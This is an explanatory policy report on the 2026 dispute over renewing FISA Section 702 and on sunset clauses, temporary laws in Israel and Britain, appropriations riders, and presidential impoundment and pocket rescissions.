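If staff used filters to read Americans' messages without logging a search, those cases would not appear in the count or in the FBI's compliance rate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* makes this objection to FBI Director Kash Patel, who told a hearing that the bureau's searches were over 99 percent compliant. Goitein had testified in January that the FBI's failure to track all its searches could mean that the true number was much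 higher. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the filters explain a small part of the fall in the count or most of it.

Congress also has fewer independent sources of information than it did in 2024. Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. The board's staff reported in April 2026 that the government had sent Congress four consecutive compliance reports on Section 702 without declassifying any of them. Members of Congress with access can read these reports, but they can't quote them in public or ask outside experts about them.

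### The case for renewing now and the case for waiting

Officials say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on information from Section 702. They credit the program with disrupting potential acts of terrorism, exposing ransomware attacks and contributing to the 2022 drone strike that killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahri (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). Officials give such warnings before every deadline. A House Intelligence Committee report (2023) quoted a senior Justice Department official who said that letting the authority expire would be a "grievous mistake."

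These claims are hard for outsiders to check but plausible, and most critics do not want to end the collection of foreigners' messages. The claims support renewing Section 702, but not necessarily renewing it unchanged. A warrant rule would restrict only searches for Americans, and nobody has shown that anything close to 60 percent of the briefing depends on those searches.

To justify a clean extension, supporters have to show that a warrant rule would do harm or is unnecessary. *Section 702*, a paper from the research institute CSIS, compares the searches to the FBI looking up a suspect's tax returns, which the government already holds lawfully. It notes that the surveillance court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2019, and a Brooklyn judge later found that the FBI's searches for one US resident's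 messages were unconstitutional. Officials also call a warrant rule too cumbersome. Agents often search early in an investigation, before they have probable cause, and sometimes search to identify victims of hacking or foreign recruitment.

The burden of a warrant rule depends on the number of searches, which is disputed. If the FBI kept running every search, it would need about 20 warrants a day at the 2025 figure of 7,413 searches and about 330 a day at the 2022 figure. If many searches go unlogged, the burden could be larger, but so would the intrusion that the rule is meant to control. Members of Congress cannot judge this without the March ruling, or at least a summary of how often staff used the filters.

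Reform groups argue that extending Section 702 without changes would waste the one moment when Congress has leverage. The Congressional Research Service supports the premise, reporting that changes to Section 702 have generally come through renewals. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) adds that Democrats and privacy-minded Republicans will have more leverage in the Congress that starts in January 2027, because Democrats won both houses in the November elections.

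Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, agrees about the leverage but draws the opposite conclusion. He supports the program, is likely to chair the committee next year, and wants to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Otherwise, he said, the law would be "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

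The dispute is close to the worked example at the start. The fallback after March 17 is the same in either Congress, but a different majority will write the bill. A Democratic Congress could pass a renewal with a warrant rule, leaving Trump to sign it or lose the program. The current Congress could instead offer a renewal of the existing law, leaving members who want a warrant to accept it without one or lose the program. Trump might upset this by again demanding something unrelated, and divisions among Democrats could also upset it. Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the most senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, both want to renew now, and in January their party's renewal bill would probably start in those committees.

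Past deadlines also give reformers less reason for confidence than they claim. Their warrant amendment lost in 2018 and tied in 2024, both times near a deadline. In 2026 they blocked a renewal only because most Democrats had another reason to vote no. Still, each deadline since 2012 has produced tighter rules on searches, though in 2026 these were only in the House's April bill. A clean extension would give up those rules as well as the warrant requirement.

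### Renewal inside a must-pass bill

Supporters of renewal have turned to must-pass bills. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching Section 702 to the annual defense authorization bill during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. He said the Senate does not have two weeks to spend on FISA alone. Warner said Section 702 could be renewed this year only as part of a larger bill, but he did not name one.

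Congress has often used such bills to extend surveillance powers, but only for short periods:

| Date | Power | Bill that carried the extension | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Patriot Act powers | Defense appropriation | Two months |
| December 2017 | Section 702 | Stopgap funding | 19 days |
| November 2019 | Patriot Act powers | Stopgap funding | Three months |
| December 2023 | Section 702 | Defense authorization | Under four months |

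These extensions gave Congress time for a separate debate. The multi-year renewals that followed were voted on separately, although the House's closed rule in April shows that a separate bill does not guarantee a vote on the warrant question. If the defense bill renewed Section 702 for several years, there would be no separate debate. A member who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense bill, including military bonuses and construction, and the leaders who negotiate the final text would decide the terms.

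On November 12, 27 groups led by Demand Progress asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill and every other must-pass bill. According to Common Dreams, they argued that reform was especially urgent because AI tools make it cheaper for the government to compile and analyze Americans' data. The top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed adding it. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden, who has held up earlier renewals, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

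The administration wants a quick decision. The attorney general, the intelligence director and the CIA director wrote to congressional leaders that any delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. According to Mother Jones, they said Trump had asked them to seek an extension now, which suggests he had at least set aside his June demand. Locke Step reports that they wanted Congress to act by December 9.

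Supporters also argue that waiting until 2027 would leave too little time to get new court orders before the old ones expire. Goitein disputes this, saying that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones continue until the court rules. A renewal in early March would therefore work if Congress restored the law before March 17. Congress could also briefly extend the current certifications. The delay would cause a gap in collection only if the new Congress and Trump failed to agree.

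In late October, neither the House nor the Senate version of the defense bill included Section 702. On December 2, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that leaders were considering combining the defense bill with the government funding bill to get both passed. This would make it even harder to vote against either one. Two days later, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision yet on whether the defense bill would renew the program or include a warrant rule.

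## Temporary laws in Israel and Britain, and experiments on how people judge them

In the United States only Congress can pass a renewal, though the president can veto it. In Israel and Britain the prime minister and cabinet stay in office only while parliament supports them, so they normally have the votes to pass their own bills and can largely decide when members debate them. The government that uses an expiring power therefore usually drafts the renewal too, and drafting the renewal helped the agency's side in the worked example.

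### Israel's temporary laws

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passes temporary laws through the same stages as permanent ones. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all new laws in the first Knesset, which began in 1949, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

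Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) extended the count to June 2018 in a longer Hebrew study, *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה*. They treated a law as temporary if its title contained the Hebrew term for a temporary provision, because the justice ministry instructs officials in its drafting guide to put the term there. Two people counting this way should get the same answer. The method misses some laws in which only certain sections expire, such as a 1999 ban on human cloning, so the true numbers are probably a little higher.

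| Ten years from | Temporary laws passed | Share of all laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 23 | 3.87% |
| 1959 | 21 | 3.53% |
| 1969 | 52 | 6.23% |
| 1979 | 74 | 10.47% |
| 1989 | 100 | 9.50% |
| 1999 | 165 | 12.10% |
| 2009 (to June 2018) | 172 | 12.77% |

The pandemic pushed the share of temporary laws much higher. Kotler Hadari (2020) reported in *The political turmoil* that 50 of the 74 laws passed in the first eight months of that year's Knesset were temporary.

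Individual Knesset members now propose a large share of Israel's ordinary laws, but temporary laws still come mainly from the government. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) reports that government bills with an end date pass significantly more often than government bills in general. The government also uses end dates to overcome objections and to avoid scrutiny by Knesset members, the press and the courts. The higher pass rate does not prove that end dates win votes, since the government may add them mostly to urgent bills that would have passed anyway.

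Bar-Siman-Tov tested the theory that legislators use temporary laws as experiments, and his findings challenge it. He and Harari-Heit note, among other failings, that there is no procedure for evaluating a temporary law and that members renew laws while knowing little about their effects. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that members sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate.

Temporary laws in Israel are sometimes extended without a debate. One temporary provision let security guards take their work guns home, and for five years the public security minister extended it at his sole discretion. Campaigners against it said nobody was collecting data on its effects. At a hearing in August 2020, a High Court judge asked the state's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?"

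Even so, Bar-Siman-Tov found that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired. He concludes that they may be a useful way to end policies, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. But the Knesset wrote some of these laws for a single occasion, and they expired because they were no longer needed. The first, in 1949, let the speaker take over the president's powers while the president was abroad. Other laws may have expired because a permanent law replaced them. The number of expired laws therefore does not show how often the Knesset reviewed a policy and decided to end it. *After the sunset*, a theoretical article, adds that a temporary law can continue to affect how organizations behave after it expires.

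### The West Bank regulations

Some of Israel's most important temporary powers have lasted for decades. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and the Knesset has extended it every year since. In 1967, after Israel captured the West Bank, the government issued emergency regulations that apply Israeli criminal law and some civil law to Israelis there, while Palestinians live under military law. Such regulations are temporary, so the Knesset passed a law to extend them. It then renewed that law for one to five years at a time, according to Libman, a legal expert at the Israel Democracy Institute.

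In June 2022 the Knesset failed to renew the regulations that apply Israeli law to settlers. Prime Minister Naftali Bennett's coalition held only 60 of the 120 seats, as The Media Line's *The Knesset Fails To Renew Regulations Applying Israel Law to Settlers* reported. The right-wing opposition under Benjamin Netanyahu supported the regulations but voted against renewing them to weaken the government. Two coalition members also voted no, and the bill lost 52 to 58 (Heritage Florida Jewish News' *Emergency bill fails; Judea, Samaria communities in crisis* (2022)).

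Before the vote, the justice minister suggested that 3,500 security prisoners might go free if the bill failed, according to Israel National News. But Israeli law automatically extends expiring laws when the Knesset dissolves. Two weeks after the vote, Bennett moved to dissolve it, partly to save the regulations, and they stayed in force (The Algemeiner's *Bill Re-Extending Israeli Laws to Citizens in Judea and Samaria Passes First* (2023)). If the government had stayed in office without passing a renewal, the regulations would have lapsed at the end of June. Because it moved to dissolve the Knesset instead, the opposition kept a law it wanted despite having voted against it.

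Netanyahu returned to office in December, and the renewal passed its first reading in January 2023 by 58 to 13, with support from Benny Gantz's National Unity party, now in opposition (Israel National News). The final reading, which extended the regulations for five years, passed by 39 to 12, with 69 of the 120 members voting neither for nor against (The Jewish Press (2023)). The regulations had not changed between the two attempts, but members had used the deadline to fight about something else, as also happened with Section 702 in June 2026.

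### Britain's scheduled votes

In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge. The first version was set to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it, eventually on a yearly basis, until a permanent law took its place in 2001.

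After the September 11 attacks, Britain's Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and renewed the power in 2003 and 2004. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that the power breached human rights, and the government let it expire three months later. The law changed at its deadline only after a court had ruled against the government, as happened with the NSA's collection of phone records in 2015.

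Control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet, replaced detention. Ministers could renew the system for a year at a time through an order that both houses could approve or reject but not amend. Parliament approved every renewal until a new law replaced the system in 2011.

The Coronavirus Act of March 2020 was due to end after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep its temporary provisions. In September 2020 members had 90 minutes to debate and voted 330 to 24 to keep them. In March 2021 they voted 484 to 76 to keep them, after a debate that also covered new lockdown rules. That October they again agreed to keep them, this time without a formal vote.

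Each motion covered all the temporary provisions together, so a member who objected only to the power to detain potentially infectious people had to vote to end the rest as well. The votes also had little effect on lockdowns, because ministers had imposed most of those rules under a public health law from 1984.

Conservative rebels won one concession from the September 2020 vote. Graham Brady, a senior Conservative, proposed an amendment that called for Parliament to vote on national restrictions before they took effect. The Speaker did not let members vote on it, but so many Conservatives supported it that ministers promised to hold such votes where possible. The rebels could not change the motion itself, but the scheduled debate gave them a chance to bargain.

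British governments usually have a single-party majority, so a routine renewal rarely puts them at risk. Israel's coalitions are often so narrow that two members can defeat a bill, as happened in 2022. An Israeli deadline is therefore more dangerous for the government, but Bar-Siman-Tov's evidence on evaluation suggests that the deadline doesn't make members better informed.

### Whether an end date makes a power easier to grant

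Governments often offer an end date to win over doubters, as the US government did with the Patriot Act. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that some Knesset members had said outright that they would oppose a law if it were permanent but accept it if it were temporary.

An end date may also help a law in court. In 2003 the Knesset passed a temporary law that barred Palestinians in the occupied territories from joining spouses in Israel. When the High Court considered it in 2006, Justices Mishael Cheshin and Eliezer Rivlin counted its temporary status in its favor. By 2012, after repeated extensions, Justice Edna Arbel thought that status might count against it.

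Passage rates in Congress are consistent with this. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied 1,025 randomly selected bills from 2007 to 2009. Congress passed 13 percent of the bills with a time limit and 5 percent of the others. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60 percent. That would raise a 5 percent chance to only 8 percent, so other differences between the bills probably explain much of the gap. For example, sponsors may negotiate an end date only when a bill has a real chance of passing.

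Underhill and Ayres avoided that problem with a randomized experiment. In 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults online and had each read about one proposed law. The law aimed either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. They wrote a liberal, a conservative and a neutral version for each aim. For example, the conservative drug law raised penalties for possession, while the liberal one legalized supervised places to use drugs.

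The law had either no end date, a standard sunset clause, or a conditional one. The standard clause ended the law after five years unless Congress renewed it. The conditional clause ended it after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants then rated their support on a scale from 1 to 7.

Across all participants, the standard clause changed support by -0.003 points and the conditional clause by +0.056, both indistinguishable from zero. The effects varied with the politics of the reader and the law:

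| Who read which law | No end date | Standard end date | Conditional end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals became about half a point more willing to accept a conservative law, while conservatives did not become more willing to accept a liberal one. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and gets nothing in return. They suggest that the effect could make legislation more conservative over time.

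The evidence for this difference is weak. Only about 60 conservatives read each version of a liberal law. Based on the published averages and standard errors, a standard end date could have lowered conservatives' support by nearly a point or raised it by 0.6, as much as liberals' support rose. Underhill and Ayres also tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Both policy goals were fairly liberal, which may have made liberals more eager to try any law that pursued them.

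The conditional clause did not get significantly more support than the standard one. People who worry about a law do not seem to find a promise of evaluation much more reassuring than a simple expiry date, at least when they read about it in a short description.

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments from 2016 in which Jewish Israelis read a proposal to let the security service use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. In the first, with 1,206 people, 60.2 percent approved a new policy when it was temporary and 55.0 percent when it was permanent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, with 402 people, 53.3 percent approved the policy when it would last six months and 52.6 percent when it had no time limit.

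The second experiment also offered the six-month version to people who had just rejected the policy without a time limit, and 11.2 percent of them changed their minds. That was about ten people in a group of 192, which would add roughly five percentage points to the vote and could matter in a close one. Motsenok and colleagues say that a shift of 11 percent of votes could decide the outcome, but the 11 percent is a share only of the opponents.

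In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the choices together. Of these, 38.7 percent rejected the policy, 43.8 percent chose one of three temporary periods, and 17.5 percent approved it permanently. Most people who chose a temporary period picked the shortest one on the list, regardless of its length. When the list began at six months, 12.6 percent chose one year, compared with 32.5 percent when it began at one year. Whoever writes the options can therefore influence how long a power lasts, much as Romer and Rosenthal's school official can influence the size of a budget.

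The largest effect was that participants were more willing to renew a policy than to adopt a new one. In the first experiment, 74.8 percent approved the policy if it was already in force, against 59.2 percent if it was new. Support rose about as much for a policy that had existed for six months as for one that had existed for five years. Participants were not told whether the policy had worked, though some may have assumed it had.

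The two studies show how an end date or an existing policy affects people's opinions when everything else is the same. They cannot show how a parliament would vote, because members also face pressure from party leaders and lobbyists, and the threat of a lapse. A cabinet can also make a renewal vote a test of loyalty, which participants did not have to consider. Bar-Siman-Tov's count covers real laws, but it cannot show what would have happened to the same bills without an end date.

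Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary law than to pass it. Even a rule requiring 61 of the Knesset's 120 members to approve an extension would have blocked the West Bank renewal on the votes cast in January 2023, when 58 and then 39 members voted yes. The coalition could probably have found the missing votes, but only by getting more of its members to turn up.

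## Riders that forbid agencies to spend money on a rule

When Congress objects to a single rule, it can add a limitation rider to the agency's annual appropriation that forbids the agency to spend money on that rule. The agency's other work continues, and Congress does not have to close the agency or wait for its powers to expire.

### How a rider works

In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to charge pesticide manufacturers more for processing the tests behind its limits on residues in food. Congress responded with a one-sentence rider in the appropriation for fiscal year 2000, which barred the agency from using the money to issue a final rule that changed the fees "as proposed at 64 Fed. Reg. 31040, or any similar proposals." The citation is to the proposal in the government's daily register. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*,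 reports that Congress repeated the rider each year through fiscal 2004. Congress then passed a law that set its own fee schedule, which made the rider unnecessary.

Whoever wrote that sentence needed to know only which proposal to stop, not what a fair fee would be. The manufacturers who would have paid had good reason to tell members about the proposal. Members also knew that blocking the rule would leave the old fees in place. A sunset clause is riskier for them because few have seen the program lapse.

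Riders are easy to write partly because House rules encourage simple wording. A funding bill is not supposed to change the law, but it may withhold money for a particular purpose. Riders therefore usually begin "None of the funds" and block an agency's plan without replacing it.

Because a rider expires with its appropriation, the agency can return to work on the rule if Congress leaves the rider out the next year. However, stopgap funding bills normally keep the previous year's conditions, so a rider can outlast its year without Congress making a new decision about it.

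The Antideficiency Act, which dates from the nineteenth century, gives riders their legal force. It forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available for a purpose. If a rider forbids an activity, no money is available for it, so even an hour of paid staff time can break the law. The agency must report a violation to the president and Congress, and officials can lose their jobs. A knowing and willful violation is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, although prosecutors appear never to have brought a case.

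In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from using its money to work bilaterally with China. The Justice Department advised that the ban intruded on the president's power over diplomacy, and the office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the spending violated the Antideficiency Act. Nobody was prosecuted, but Congress cut the office's next budget by about a third.

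A rider may have less effect on an agency that can pay for the work from other sources, such as user fees, or that leaves enforcement to the states, according to Copeland's Congressional Research Service report, *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* (2008). Copeland found four types of restriction in the appropriations act for 2008, but the examples below come from various years.

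| Type of restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| Stops an agency from finalizing a particular proposed rule | The EPA's pesticide fees, fiscal 2000–2004 |
| Stops regulatory activity in a whole area | A freeze on new fuel-economy standards for cars, fiscal 1996–2001 |
| Stops an agency from carrying out or enforcing a rule it has already issued | A 1987 rule on who could use the Indian Health Service, blocked from 1988 to at least 2009 |
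| Stops an agency until it meets a condition | Long-distance access for Mexican trucks, which had to wait for safety inspections, fiscal 2002 |

### The ergonomics rule, 1995–2001

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) spent the 1990s working on an ergonomics rule to prevent workplace injuries from heavy lifting, repetitive movements and awkward postures. Unions wanted it, while business groups called it expensive and vague. OSHA circulated a draft in early 1995, soon after Republicans had won both houses of Congress. That July, a bill cutting spending already approved for the year also barred OSHA from issuing an ergonomics rule or even proposing one.

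| Fiscal year | Rider against the rule | What OSHA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Yes, from July | Circulated a draft before the rider |
| 1996 | Yes | Issued no proposal |
| 1997 | No, after the House voted narrowly to remove it | Issued no proposal |
| 1998 | Yes | Issued no proposal |
| 1999 | No, but Congress paid for a scientific review | Prepared a proposal |
| 2000 | No | Proposed the rule in November 1999 |
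| 2001 | House voted for one, but it was not enacted | Issued the final rule in November 2000 |

President Clinton opposed the last attempt to block the rule, and the dispute helped delay the funding bill for OSHA's parent department until after the 2000 election. OSHA published the final rule a week after the election. The agency estimated the rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and save $9.1 billion, mostly by preventing injuries. Business groups expected far higher costs.

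In January 2001 the National Academy of Sciences published the review that Congress had funded. It found that heavy lifting and repetitive, forceful work contributed to back, hand and arm disorders, and that workplace changes could reduce them. In March Congress voted to overturn the rule anyway, and the new president, George W. Bush, signed the resolution. The review did not endorse OSHA's rule, so members could accept its findings and still think the rule too broad. The votes closely followed party lines, though, so the review seems to have changed few of them.

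Congress overturned the ergonomics rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives it a fast procedure for passing resolutions that reject new rules. The president can veto such a resolution, so it rarely succeeds against a rule from the president's own administration. According to Copeland, agencies submitted nearly 48,000 final rules in the act's first 12 years, and the ergonomics rule was the only one Congress overturned. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form without a new law. Congress has used the act much more often since 2017, again mostly just after a change of president.

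The riders probably delayed the ergonomics rule enough for a president who opposed it to take office before it had any practical effect, though they did not end it themselves. It is harder to tell how much of the delay they caused, because OSHA proposed nothing in fiscal 1997 even though no rider blocked the rule that year, and the rule was complicated enough to take years without obstruction.

### What counts of riders show

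MacDonald measured how often Congress uses riders in this way. In an earlier article, *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over the Bureaucracy* (2010), he argued that riders give Congress influence it would otherwise lack. According to his summary of one of its findings, Congress passed more riders against regulations under divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses. The evidence covered 1989 to 2009.

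His 2013 study measured how long such riders last. He searched the same 21 years of appropriations laws, except those that fund Congress itself, for the words "no" and "none," and read each passage he found. He identified 105 distinct riders that blocked regulatory work. Half lasted two years or less, but the average was nearly five because a few continued for decades.

He then estimated that once one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, the yearly rate at which Congress dropped riders that began under divided government rose by 40 to 72 percent. The largest increases came in the first year of unified control. If Congress would otherwise drop one rider in five each year, a 72 percent increase would raise that to about one in three.

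This fits the theory that members of Congress use riders when they lack a friendly president. Members who trust the White House can settle a disagreement with an agency by telephone. Evidence for the opposite case, that riders last longer while the same divided government continues, was weaker. It appeared only after MacDonald adjusted for other factors, and only at a loose standard of statistical significance. He suggests that some riders end early because the two sides reach a compromise.

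In *The Constraining Power of the Purse* (2019), Bolton and Thrower measure how much discretion Congress leaves the executive by the money it gives agencies and the limits it attaches to that money. They find that Congress leaves less discretion when it disagrees with the president. In *Checks in the Balance* (2022), they argue that Congress can restrain a president this way only if it has enough capacity, including staff, money and expertise. Writing a single rider takes little knowledge, but finding the right target among thousands of agency decisions requires people to read them.

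A count of riders does not show that agencies behaved differently because of them. An agency may have been about to drop a rule anyway, or it may pursue the same goal through informal guidance. Counting can also miss a rider's influence. In 2001 the House voted to forbid the Department of Transportation to process applications from Mexican trucking companies, which the Bush administration wanted to admit under a trade agreement. The ban never became law, but it led the White House to negotiate, and the negotiations produced safety standards written by Congress and $140 million for inspection stations.

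The same dispute shows how a count can overstate a rider's effect. At the end of 2007 Congress forbade the department to spend money to "establish" a pilot program for Mexican trucks. MacDonald describes this rider as blocking the program. The department argued that it had already established the program that September, and kept it running. Congress stopped the program in March 2009 with a new rider that also barred spending to continue it.

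Surveys of officials come closer to measuring influence. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin 2014) uses a survey that asked senior federal executives how much influence the White House and Congress had over their agencies. They reported less congressional influence, relative to the White House, in agencies that answered to more committees. An agency with many overseers can receive conflicting instructions and follow the ones it prefers. Appropriations avoid some of this because one subcommittee in each house writes most of an agency's funding bill, and the bill's instructions are binding. The survey asked about influence in general, so it does not show how officials respond to a particular rider.

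### Whether riders make policy without deliberation

In *Regulation of Government Agencies Through Limitation Riders* (1987), the legal scholar Neal Devins objected to riders because he thought Congress makes policy badly through spending bills. The committees that write these bills work to a deadline and concentrate on money, while other committees have experience with the underlying law and responsibility for it. A rider may receive little debate, and members who dislike it have to weigh it against a bill that funds whole departments. A rider also leaves the original statute unchanged, so an agency can have a legal duty to regulate and no money to do it.

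Elbridge Gerry's warning about vetoes applies to agency rules too, since a president who likes a rule can veto an ordinary bill that would block it. For this reason, MacDonald considers it an advantage that riders are part of a must-pass bill.

Some riders also get a separate vote. The House held one on the ergonomics rider in 1996 and another in 2000, with opposite results. The agency's rule would have taken effect without any vote. A rider can also postpone a decision while Congress works on a permanent solution, as happened with the pesticide fees. That example is only a partial reply to Devins, because Congress put the fee law in an appropriations bill too.

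Devins's objection is most persuasive for riders that Congress keeps renewing. A block of a year or two preserves the existing policy while members argue, but a block that lasts two decades is itself a policy, which no committee may have examined since it began. The 1987 Indian Health Service rule was in this position by 2009, and the riders on gun research and medical cannabis raise the same problem. Annual renewal should give members a chance to reconsider, but it is easier for supporters to keep an old rider in the text than for opponents to get it removed.

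### When the executive refuses to spend

Riders stop agencies from doing things, so they are useful against a president who wants to do more than Congress wants. They cannot make a president carry out a program that Congress has funded. Refusing to spend appropriated money is called impoundment, and President Nixon did it so often that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974.

Under the act, the president may ask Congress to cancel, or rescind, money it has already approved. The administration can hold the money back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request, but must release it if Congress does not agree in that time. Congress approved about $9 billion in cuts through this procedure in 2025.

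Most agencies' annual money expires on September 30. If the president asks Congress to cancel funds less than 45 days before that date, the money can expire before the waiting period ends, which is called a "pocket rescission". Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that the administration must normally spend the money if Congress does nothing, but after a late request the money expires instead. The yearly expiry date is supposed to make agencies return to Congress, but in this case it works in the president's favor.

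A pocket rescission gives a president more control over spending than a veto does. Kiewiet and McCubbins found that the veto helps presidents who want to spend less than Congress, but a president who vetoes a funding bill loses the whole bill. With a pocket rescission, the president can sign the bill and let the items he doesn't want expire. Senator Mike Rounds compared it to a line-item veto, according to *The Topline* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's appropriations newsletter. In 1998, the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the president a line-item veto.

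In August 2025 President Trump used a pocket rescission on $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years. Aid groups had already sued to make the government spend its aid money, but in September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding the money. The court said the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the 1974 act did not allow the lawsuit, and gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. It also said its order was not a final decision, as Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) notes. The money expired without a ruling on whether the pocket rescission was legal.

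On September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, Trump again proposed to cancel funding, this time $810 million from 11 accounts. The largest part, about $567 million, was for refugees and other new arrivals. The House had already left Washington until after the November elections. Nearly all the money was for domestic programs, so the court's concern about foreign affairs would carry less weight than before.

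Four days later GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) repeated the office's view that the president may not withhold money past its expiry date. The act requires the administration to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill to cancel it. The White House replies that the act does not expressly prohibit a late request. GAO has the better reading, because the 45-day limit would otherwise have no effect on requests made in the last weeks of the year. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed the opinion and called GAO "hyper partisan".

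GAO has also found violations that did not involve a late request. On September 30, 2026, it concluded that the health department had unlawfully withheld $78 million in 2025 from an agency that funds health care research, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. Most of that agency's staff had left or been forced out, including everyone who managed its outside grants, so releasing the money would achieve little with no one left to award it.

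The Energy Department moved money instead of withholding it. For fiscal 2025, Congress provided $137 million for wind energy and $318 million for solar. The department planned to spend $29.8 million on wind and $41.9 million on solar, and to use much of the rest for energy sources it preferred. GAO found this unlawful in June 2026, according to a statement by the two Democrats who requested the review (*GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*, EIN Presswire, 2026). GAO told the department to report an Antideficiency Act violation if it had spent more on any program than Congress provided.

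The energy case matters most for riders because it concerns the law that enforces them. An agency that spends money on an activity a rider forbids commits the same kind of violation, so if the administration can ignore GAO in the energy case, it may be able to ignore GAO on riders too. The executive can also weaken riders indirectly. One party in Congress often accepts a rider in return for money for its own priorities, and it has less reason to agree if the president can later cancel the money but leave the rider in force.

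### Who can enforce a spending law

Courts protect Congress's spending decisions less than its other laws. Appropriations law "is often exempt from judicial review", according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026). In August 2025 the Supreme Court, by 5 to 4, sent most claims over canceled research grants to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court that mainly awards money. Law professor Steve Vladeck, in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*, calls the First Amendment the most promising remaining route for grant holders in the ordinary federal courts. An appeals court ruled in May 2026 that University of California researchers would probably win on First Amendment grounds because the government had ended their grants to suppress views it disliked. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The First Amendment argument does not help people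 whose programs the administration canceled merely to save money.

Courts have been firmer about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. Congress protected the bureau from hostile members by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and Vought, who is also its acting director, refused. On September 25, 2026, a federal court in Oregon became the third to rule against him, and the first to find that he had violated the Constitution's separation of powers (The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026)).

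The most direct remedy for impoundment is a lawsuit by the comptroller general, who heads GAO. The 1974 act authorizes no one else to sue, according to the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026), in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*. GAO reported about a dozen violations by Trump's budget office but had not sued by November 2026, despite support for a lawsuit from members of both parties. The last permanent comptroller general retired at the end of 2025, and an acting head has run the office since.

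Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to be comptroller general. The term is 15 years and the president cannot remove a comptroller general, so Ueland could stay until 2041. In written answers to senators in 2025, he supported Trump's position on restoring the power to impound money. At his hearing in November 2026, he promised to fulfill the duties of the office and said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" (WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*). On December 1, a Senate committee voted 8 to 7 along party lines to send his nomination to the full Senate (FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*).

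Even a comptroller general who is independent of the president may not enforce the act if he does not believe in it. Goldsmith notes that some Republican senators may sincerely regard the act as unconstitutional, while others see GAO as biased toward Democrats. A comptroller general who shared either view could decline to sue, and GAO's legal opinions might also change.

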